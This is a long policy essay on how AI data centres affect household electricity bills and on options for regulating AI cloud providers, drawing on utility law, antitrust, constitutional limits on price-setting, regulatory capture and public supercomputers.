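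Evidence from before the largest AI projects is fairly reassuring about electricity prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, because their utilities spread fixed costs over more sales. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in December 2024 that data centres were then paying the full cost of their service, but expected further growth to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

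Studies of wholesale prices and future costs are less reassuring. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) cites a finding that data centres raised wholesale prices in Virginia by about 7 per cent between 2015 and 2024. It also cites a projection that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise average American generation costs by 8 per cent by 2030. Neither figure translates directly into household bills, because generation is only part of what households pay for.

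Crampes and Estache's own model shows why the timing matters. Before the data centre arrives, the price covers the operating cost of a unit of electricity, c, and the cost of the capacity to produce it, r. If the data centre takes x units from existing customers before anyone can build a new plant, the price in a competitive market becomes

price = c + r + b × x

where b measures how quickly customers' willingness to pay rises as power gets scarcer. Once new plants open, the price can return to c + r. But existing customers recover their losses only if the data centre finances its own capacity and can't bargain for excessively favourable terms. The model also assumes that new plants cost no more than old ones. American utilities now often pay more for new equipment, so the recovery may be incomplete even when the data centre pays its way.

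The price rise can also cross state lines. PJM holds auctions to make sure it will have enough power plants, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centres. Households in New Jersey pay part of that, and Virginia's tariff can't protect them.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026 President Trump announced a promise by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI to keep the cost of powering their data centres off household bills. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies will build or buy the new power they need, pay for grid upgrades, and pay for what utilities build for them even if the companies don't use it. They also promise local jobs and, where possible, to make their back-up generators available during shortages.

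Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the pledge as industry self-commitment in place of new legal mandates. Someone must still calculate the full cost of serving each data centre, and Martin and Peskoe think commissions struggle to check that calculation. If a company and a utility agree on too low a figure, the company can honour the pledge and still pass costs on to other customers.

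In July more than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) credits the pledge with savings that include at least $1.4 billion over 15 years for NiSource customers in Indiana. That would average about $190 a year for each of NiSource's roughly 500,000 electricity customers in the state. The savings are a projection and depend on Amazon and Alphabet staying for all 15 years.

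Congress may write part of the pledge into law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52 to 0 on 21 July. But the bill would only require state commissions to consider making customers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, according to the committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). A commission could hold a hearing and decide against imposing that requirement.

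### A utility with no households

Indiana has tried to separate the costs more completely. NiSource's local electricity company created a sister company, GenCo, to own power plants built for data centres. *Inside America's First Data Center-Only Utility* (Thorsberg, 2026) presents GenCo as the first American utility of its kind. GenCo sells the power to the local company, which delivers it to the data centre under a special contract. Households don't repay the cost of the plants, because the plants never enter the local company's rate base.

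This arrangement is simpler than dividing the cost of one shared fleet of plants, where each party can hire an expert to defend a different split. If a data centre closes early, payments under its contract and NiSource's shareholders should cover the loss. But NiSource owns both companies, and they use the same wires. NiSource has a reason to charge the cost of shared staff and equipment to the company whose customers can't leave, so the state commission still has to inspect the accounts.

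### Leaving the grid

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own power. Pomerantz cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site off the grid in West Texas. That site could run between 3.8 and 5 million chips. Microsoft and Chevron are planning a similar site of about two gigawatts 30 miles away. The White House praises the cloud company Crusoe for running a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, entirely on its own gas plant and batteries.

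Such a site needs no connection study or large-load tariff. It usually still needs an air pollution permit, but an environmental agency issues that. Some states encourage the move. In Utah, a customer expecting to need at least 100 megawatts may arrange its own supply if the local utility can't serve it without major upgrades.

Going off-grid spares households the cost of new lines, but the developer has to buy enough spare generators to cover breakdowns, competing with other buyers for scarce gas turbines. Many of the announced projects are speculative, but if developers built all of those that the research firm BloombergNEF tracks, emissions from American power generation would rise by 20 to 33 per cent, according to a Bloomberg report that Pomerantz cites.

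Pomerantz wants governments to offer data centres faster connections in return for terms that benefit other customers. That seems better than simply making the terms stricter, because a commission can bargain only with a developer that still wants to connect.

### What commissions can't ask

By law, commissions judge whether prices are fair and supply is reliable. The disputes Glosser describes are about who caused a cost, whether a utility spent prudently, and who pays if demand never appears. A cluster can pass all of these tests while training a dangerous model with weak security, and can fail them while doing medical research. A commission that refused power because it disapproved of a model would probably lose in court, since most state laws forbid undue discrimination between customers.

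The regulator also has limited information. The applicant may be a landlord that hasn't yet found a tenant, and the tenant may change without affecting the electricity contract. A developer could spread its chips over several 24-megawatt sites, each just below Virginia's threshold and holding 12,000 to 16,000 chips. Maryland's definition, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers only customers that need at least 100 megawatts and whose average use exceeds 80 per cent of their peak, so it would exclude a huge cluster that averaged 75 per cent. These thresholds make sense for protecting the grid but would work poorly for finding AI developers.

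Supporters of using commissions can reply that connection rules, unlike any cloud law, already cover every builder that needs the grid. Meta has to apply for power, although customer checks miss it and the Vanderbilt draft exempts it. Builders also apply years before their chips arrive, which gives a government time to ask questions. Legislators could require each large applicant to name the owner and the expected tenant, state the planned number of chips, and report later changes to whichever agency keeps a register of clusters. They wouldn't need to turn commissions into AI regulators, or give them power over cloud services as some campaigners propose.

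That would take a developer a few hours of paperwork, too little to make it leave the grid. A security review that added a year to the wait might make some developers leave. The most likely to go would be those that can afford to build their own power plants, and these developers also train the most capable models.

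## Who would regulate, and under what authority

A law on cloud providers has to name the companies it covers and the agency that enforces it. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) asks which layers of the AI industry need regulation and which tools of utility law suit each layer. For cloud providers, the companies covered should probably differ from one tool to the next, because a company with no customers to treat unfairly can still threaten security.

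### Which companies to cover

The Vanderbilt draft sets no minimum size because, as Ramzanali explains, small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and new entrants should meet the same standards as everyone else. But the draft also extends the Federal Trade Commission's authority to non-profit organisations, which that reasoning doesn't cover. A university consortium that gives outside scientists free time on its machines might therefore break the ban on free credits.

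Ramzanali exempts private clouds because companies of every size still run some of their own computers, which would make a rule covering them all hard to administer, and because a company that serves only itself does not distort a market. Ramzanali accepts that a developer such as Meta could still own both the cluster and the AI laboratory. The exemption is reasonable as competition policy, since Meta has no cloud customers to push to the back of a queue, but a security policy with the same exemption would miss some of the largest clusters in the world.

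The draft may also miss some rented clusters. It uses NIST's definition of cloud computing, "on-demand network access to a shared pool" of resources that customers can take up and release quickly. A cluster that a neocloud builds for one developer under a five-year contract is neither shared nor available on demand. NIST also classes equipment reserved for one organisation as a private cloud, even when another company owns and runs it. CoreWeave or Nscale could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply to its biggest contracts, where the case for equal treatment is strongest.

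It would be better to count the chips that a company makes available to others under any kind of contract, and to set a separate threshold for each duty:

| Duty | Companies it should cover |
|---|---|
| Registering clusters | Every owner of a large cluster, including private ones |
| Checking customers | Everyone who rents out large clusters, including resellers |
| Equal treatment | Companies with more than, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents for rent |
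| Separate management | Companies above that size that also develop leading AI models |

A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents is half a per cent of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. It would cover the hyperscalers and CoreWeave, whose gigawatt of active power could run about 500,000 chips. A neocloud with one modest cluster would only have to register it and check its customers. The law would have to count the chips of companies with a common owner together, or a large provider could split into smaller companies to stay below the threshold.

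### Comparing the possible regulators

| Body | Expertise | Jurisdiction | Speed | Independence | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State utility commissions | Prices and service quality | One state each | Months to years | Varies, and some states elect commissioners | They also set what data centres pay for power |
| New federal commission | None at first | Nationwide | Years to set up | Depends on who can dismiss its members | Few, if its task is narrow |
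| BIS | Chips and ownership | Exports and American chips abroad | Can act at once | Low | Trade and diplomacy |
| FTC and Justice Department | Competition | Nationwide | Years per case | More at the FTC than at the Justice Department | Few |
| Department of Homeland Security | Attacks and outages | Nationwide | Fast in an emergency | Low | Security comes before fair access |

Nie and colleagues would start with the state utility commissions, which already exist and know how to enforce equal treatment. PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) ranks them among the most important decision-makers on where data centres go. But a developer in California may rent chips in Ohio from a company based in Washington, and it is unclear which state should hear a complaint.

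Natural gas once posed the same problem. In the 1930s the Hope Natural Gas Company sold most of its gas at the West Virginia border to companies that distributed it in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Its biggest customer, East Ohio Gas, had the same parent, Standard Oil of New Jersey. Ohio could regulate what households paid East Ohio, but not what East Ohio paid Hope. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944) recounts that state commissions found it difficult or impossible to learn what interstate gas cost to deliver, so Congress gave the task to a federal commission in 1938. Ohio's commission would have similar trouble today checking what Google's cloud business pays Google for its TPU chips.

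A federal commission would solve the jurisdiction problem. In *AI Infrastructure Is a New Asset Class*, Tews (2026) complains that the federal government still treats broadband, electricity and computing as separate subjects, and that carriers must serve the public while hyperscalers may withdraw through private contracts. Yet Tews wants Congress to speed up permits for power lines without creating new agencies. Faster permits would ease the electricity shortage but leave carriers and hyperscalers with unequal duties.

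Congress usually protects a commission's independence by giving its members fixed terms. That protection has looked weaker since March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without accusing them of misconduct.

Ramzanali would use the existing competition agencies. Under the draft, the FTC, the Justice Department, any state attorney general and any injured customer could sue. Having so many possible plaintiffs would make a violation less likely to go unpunished, but courts in different states could interpret "similarly situated" differently. Lawsuits are also slow. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, by which time an AI chip bought when the suit was filed would have been nearly five years old.

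BIS can move much faster, as it showed in November 2026, and it knows how to trace who owns a company. But it has no experience judging fair prices or service, and its decisions tend to follow trade negotiations, which should not delay a start-up's complaint about slow delivery.

### When two agencies disagree

Suppose Congress creates a commission that enforces equal treatment of customers at American providers' sites worldwide. One provider refuses to rent 400 B200 chips in Japan to a Singapore start-up because it suspects the start-up has a Chinese parent company. The commission checks the company registers, finds no such parent and orders the provider to deliver within ten days.

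On the sixth day, BIS tells the provider in writing that the start-up does have a hidden Chinese parent. The chips come to 14.4 million TPP, above the export limit of 12 million, so the provider needs a licence. BIS has classified its evidence, so the provider can't show it to the commission. The provider may commit an export offence if it delivers the chips, but if it doesn't, it defies the commission and may owe the start-up damages.

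The law could settle this in advance by giving the export order priority and protecting a provider that obeys it. The commission would also need staff with security clearance to read the evidence. BIS should have to confirm the order within, say, 30 days or withdraw it, because otherwise a single letter could shut out a customer permanently.

Putting both tasks in one agency would avoid contradictory instructions, but it would hide the conflict between them, not resolve it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after critics complained that it usually put promotion ahead of regulation. It seems better to leave exports and customer identity to BIS and make a specialised FTC office responsible for equal treatment, with both agencies using the same register of clusters. Detailed price control would require a full commission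 with accountants and hearings, which is another reason to avoid it.

### Why Congress would have to act

The common-carrier rules in Title II of the Communications Act may not offer a quick route to regulating AI cloud providers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relied on them for its net neutrality rules, which banned blocking or slowing broadband traffic, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban on 2 January 2025 in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*.

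The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) depends on two definitions in the Communications Act. A *telecommunications service* transmits information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user specifies. An *information service* offers a capability for storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information, among other things. A company can be a common carrier only to the extent that it provides a telecommunications service. The court classified broadband as an information service because it lets customers retrieve information that other companies have stored.

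Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?* calls this reasoning absurd because, by the same logic, a telephone would stop being a communications tool as soon as somebody used it to call an automated assistant. The objection has some force for broadband, but it doesn't help the case for regulating the cloud. Training an AI model transforms data, and even the FCC's order listed cloud storage, cloud computing and machine learning among the activities of information services.

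Agency rules on such questions have also been unstable. The FCC treated broadband as common carriage from 2015, stopped under President Trump and started again under President Biden. Courts upheld the first two decisions, despite the contradiction between them, because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI clusters will probably lose in court. Even if it won, the next administration could drop the rule before a new data centre had paid for itself.

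Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts may also require clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates something of vast economic and political importance. The judges who suspended the FCC's net neutrality order in August 2024 thought the doctrine probably applied. The final ruling did not need to decide the point, but a cloud company challenging regulation would raise it.

States have more freedom to regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the FCC probably can't override state rules in an area it has no power to regulate, and that California, Washington and New York already have net neutrality rules. A state could pass a law regulating cloud providers on the same reasoning. The providers would argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, and Congress could override it.

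Congress has so far been much more willing to act on electricity than on AI. In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). That same week, St. George expected no early vote on AI regulation (2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). By October lawmakers were considering further costs and restrictions for data centres, and ways to speed up construction of power projects (Harder, 2026, *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*). A cloud law might pass as part of such a package.

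### Constitutional limits on prices

If Congress authorised price control, the Constitution would still limit how low prices could be set, because a price low enough to ruin the owner can amount to taking property without compensation. The test comes from the Hope case, in which the Federal Power Commission valued the company's interstate property at $33.7 million and allowed a return of 6.5 per cent, or about $2.2 million a year. Hope had been earning at least $5.8 million and wanted 8 per cent on $66 million, a figure based on the cost of replacing its equipment.

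The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the commission. It held that courts should judge a price order by its overall result, not by the formula behind it. The result should let investors earn about as much as they would in other businesses with similar risks, and let the company keep its credit and attract new capital. By that standard, a 6.5 per cent return would probably be too low for CoreWeave, which has had to pay 9.25 per cent to borrow, but it might be enough for Google.

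The ruling also covers property that wears out or runs out, such as gas wells. The Court held that a company has no right to recover more than it invested, so a regulator could write off AI chips at their purchase price, whatever a replacement would cost. The Court also repeated that regulation does not guarantee a company a profit, so a cloud provider that lost its customers couldn't make the regulator cover the loss.

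*Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989) left the law less settled. The Supreme Court let Pennsylvania keep the cost of cancelled nuclear plants out of electricity prices, but warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it switched between pricing methods so that investors bore the losses from bad investments and missed the gains from good ones. *Economic Due Process For Public Utilities* (1991) expresses the fear that the Court was moving back towards strict review of prices. With AI chips, a regulator would be strongly tempted to switch. It would prefer to base prices on the chips' original cost during a shortage, and on their market value once newer chips were available.

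A duty to house competitors' equipment, like the one in Vermont's bill, raises a different property claim. In 1994 a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule that made telephone companies give rivals space in their buildings, because Congress had not clearly authorised it and the owners might be entitled to compensation. Congress gave the FCC that authority in 1996. Vermont could defend its rule more easily if competitors paid a reasonable rent.

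### Free-speech claims

Providers may also argue that a duty to serve forces them to support speech they dislike. Nie and colleagues note that several states' attempts to treat Google's search engine or social networks as common carriers have met legal challenges, partly because those services adapt what they show to each user. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression that the Constitution protects.

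A company that rents out chips doesn't choose or arrange content for an audience, and few people would mistake a customer's website for the company's own opinion. The free-speech objection is stronger for Amazon's Bedrock, because Amazon selects the AI models it offers there. Requiring Amazon to carry every lawful model would be a little like requiring a bookshop to stock every book. Congress could avoid most of this objection by limiting the duty to carry to chips, storage and network connections.

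Customers have free-speech rights too. An agency that withheld chips because of the opinions a model might express would face much greater legal risk than one that based its decision on the size of a cluster or the identity of its owner.

### Capture and political pressure

Economists call it *capture* when a regulator comes to protect the companies it supervises. This can happen without bribery, because officials meet those companies every week, depend on them for information and may later work for them, while most customers never attend a hearing.

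The usual American example of a regulator keeping out new competitors is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until deregulation. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and it approved none of them. A cloud regulator that licensed large clusters could shut out new companies in the same way. Existing electricity companies may be another obstacle. Pomerantz expects them to fight at least as hard as data-centre developers against faster grid connections on terms that benefit other customers.

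The best protection against regulatory capture is to give the regulator little discretion over who may enter the market. The law could list the conditions for a licence and require the regulator to approve any applicant who meets them within 90 days of applying. The law could also provide money to pay for an advocate for small customers, as many states do in electricity cases.

A government can also use a regulator against its critics. In 2018 New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that the group had plausibly alleged that she unlawfully coerced those companies to punish its speech, but an appeals court ruled in 2025 that she was personally immune from damages. The Supreme Court's ruling helps protect critics, but it came six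 years after Vullo's action. A critic could go without insurance for years while waiting for such a ruling, and a website that lost its servers would probably shut down within a week.

A cloud company that needed the regulator's approval for its next cluster would quickly comply with an informal request to drop a customer. Any official order to drop a customer should therefore be in writing, cite a specific law and expire within days unless a judge confirms it. Providers should also have to record informal requests and report them to a court or a legislative committee. Fixed terms for commissioners would help less, because the pressure might come from the commissioners themselves.

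### Rules that stop at the border

A national regulator can't control a provider that has no business in its country. Bryson, in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, proposes that willing governments sign treaties to share tax revenue from large technology companies and penalise those that break the agreed rules. Governments could join and leave quickly. No country would have a veto, and a decision might need the support of governments representing 70 per cent of the population covered.

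Such a treaty could secure fair terms and prices, because providers would not want to lose customers in member countries. It would do less for security, because a developer could avoid its rules by using just one country outside the treaty with enough electricity and chips. The United States would be hard to replace as a member because of its large providers and the reach of its export law.

### The record of the Federal Power Commission

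The Hope case, which the commission won, shows how long these safeguards can take. Cleveland and Akron complained about Hope's prices in July 1938, the commission ruled in May 1942, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling in January 1944. At that pace, a cloud customer's complaint would be resolved only after the chips in question had been replaced.

The commission found that Hope had overcharged East Ohio by $3.2 million in 1940 alone, but it had no power to order refunds. Households had some protection because East Ohio had been collecting a disputed sum under bond since mid-1939, so that Ohio's own regulator could later decide who should have it. A cloud law could likewise require a provider to set aside disputed charges while a complaint is pending.

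The commission's later history is more discouraging. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that it also had to regulate the prices of thousands of gas producers. By 1960 it was so far behind that it did not expect to catch up until 2043, even if its staff tripled. Its price limits applied only to gas sold across state lines. In the 1970s producers therefore preferred to sell within their own states, where prices were higher, and the rest of the country ran short.

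The commission failed mainly because it had far too many prices to set and sellers had a legal way around them, not because of capture or political revenge. Deadlines and a refund account would have improved the Hope case but would not have prevented the commission's backlog. In cloud computing, the ways around regulation would be private clusters and foreign data centres. A regulator that supervised perhaps a dozen large providers and set no prices would have a much better chance of keeping up with its work.

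### Public clusters

A government could also buy chips and rent them out itself. Sitaraman and Narechania suggested this as a supplement to regulation in *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* (2024). They imagined a publicly run supercomputer for government agencies and researchers, which could also offer businesses a cheaper alternative to the big providers.

Britain already has something similar on a small scale. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. It would have room for a university that needed 1,000 chips and a start-up that needed 4,000. Its computing power is about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so a public cluster of this size would help small users without challenging the large developers.

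A government that owns a cluster can serve customers that private providers neglect, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule. Its accounts would also show what computing costs, which a regulator otherwise has to learn from the companies it supervises. In the United States, the Constitution would bind a public provider directly, so the provider generally couldn't turn away a lawful customer because of the customer's opinions, whereas a private company may.

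Someone would still have to ration access to the machines, and in a shortage the government's purchases would leave fewer chips for other customers. The larger difficulty is keeping the cluster up to date, because politicians would rather fund a new supercomputer than keep replacing its chips. If chips last five years, a cluster that cost $500 million needs about $100 million a year for replacements, plus electricity and staff.

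### Critical infrastructure and foreign ownership

The US government recognises 16 sectors as *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. Cloud computing currently falls under the information technology sector. Ramzanali wants cloud computing to have its own sector, and the draft would give the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to create one.

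Designation would let officials share more intelligence about threats and keep track of important data centres. It would be a sensible response to large outages, though it wouldn't by itself oblige a provider to do much. Its strongest effect could come from the Defense Production Act, which Ramzanali says the government could use to allocate cloud capacity for defence. In a shortage, the military would then get capacity first, so a start-up might wait longer.

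Ramzanali would also bar investors from China, Russia and other "foreign adversary" countries from holding 25 per cent or more of a cloud provider. Congress has long limited foreign ownership of banks, broadcasters, airlines and nuclear plants, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok in America unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. A government committee already reviews sensitive foreign investments case by case, but a fixed limit would be more predictable.

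The draft goes further, though, and requires every director of a covered provider to be an American citizen, even if the company is foreign. Britain's Nscale and the Dutch-based Nebius might have to replace most of their boards to keep serving American customers, which would weaken two of the hyperscalers' competitors for little gain in security.

Ownership of a cloud provider is also a poor guide to who can access its computers. Ramzanali describes an investigation that found Microsoft had used staff in China for nearly a decade to support a cloud product that the Defense Department relied on. Microsoft would have passed any ownership test, but a rule about who may administer sensitive systems would have addressed the risk.

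### Relying on competition law

The remaining option is to pass no economic rules for the cloud and leave the competition agencies to bring cases under existing law. This avoids imposing new duties on companies that have done nothing wrong and lets courts order remedies that fit the evidence. It suits the general cloud better than AI clusters, because market power in the general cloud has lasted long enough that winning a slow case would still be worthwhile.

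A successful antitrust case may still end in regulation. In 1982 AT&T settled a government antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. For more than a decade, those companies had to ask a federal judge, Harold Greene, for permission to enter new lines of business. He did the work of a utility regulator without the engineers and accountants that a commission would have had.
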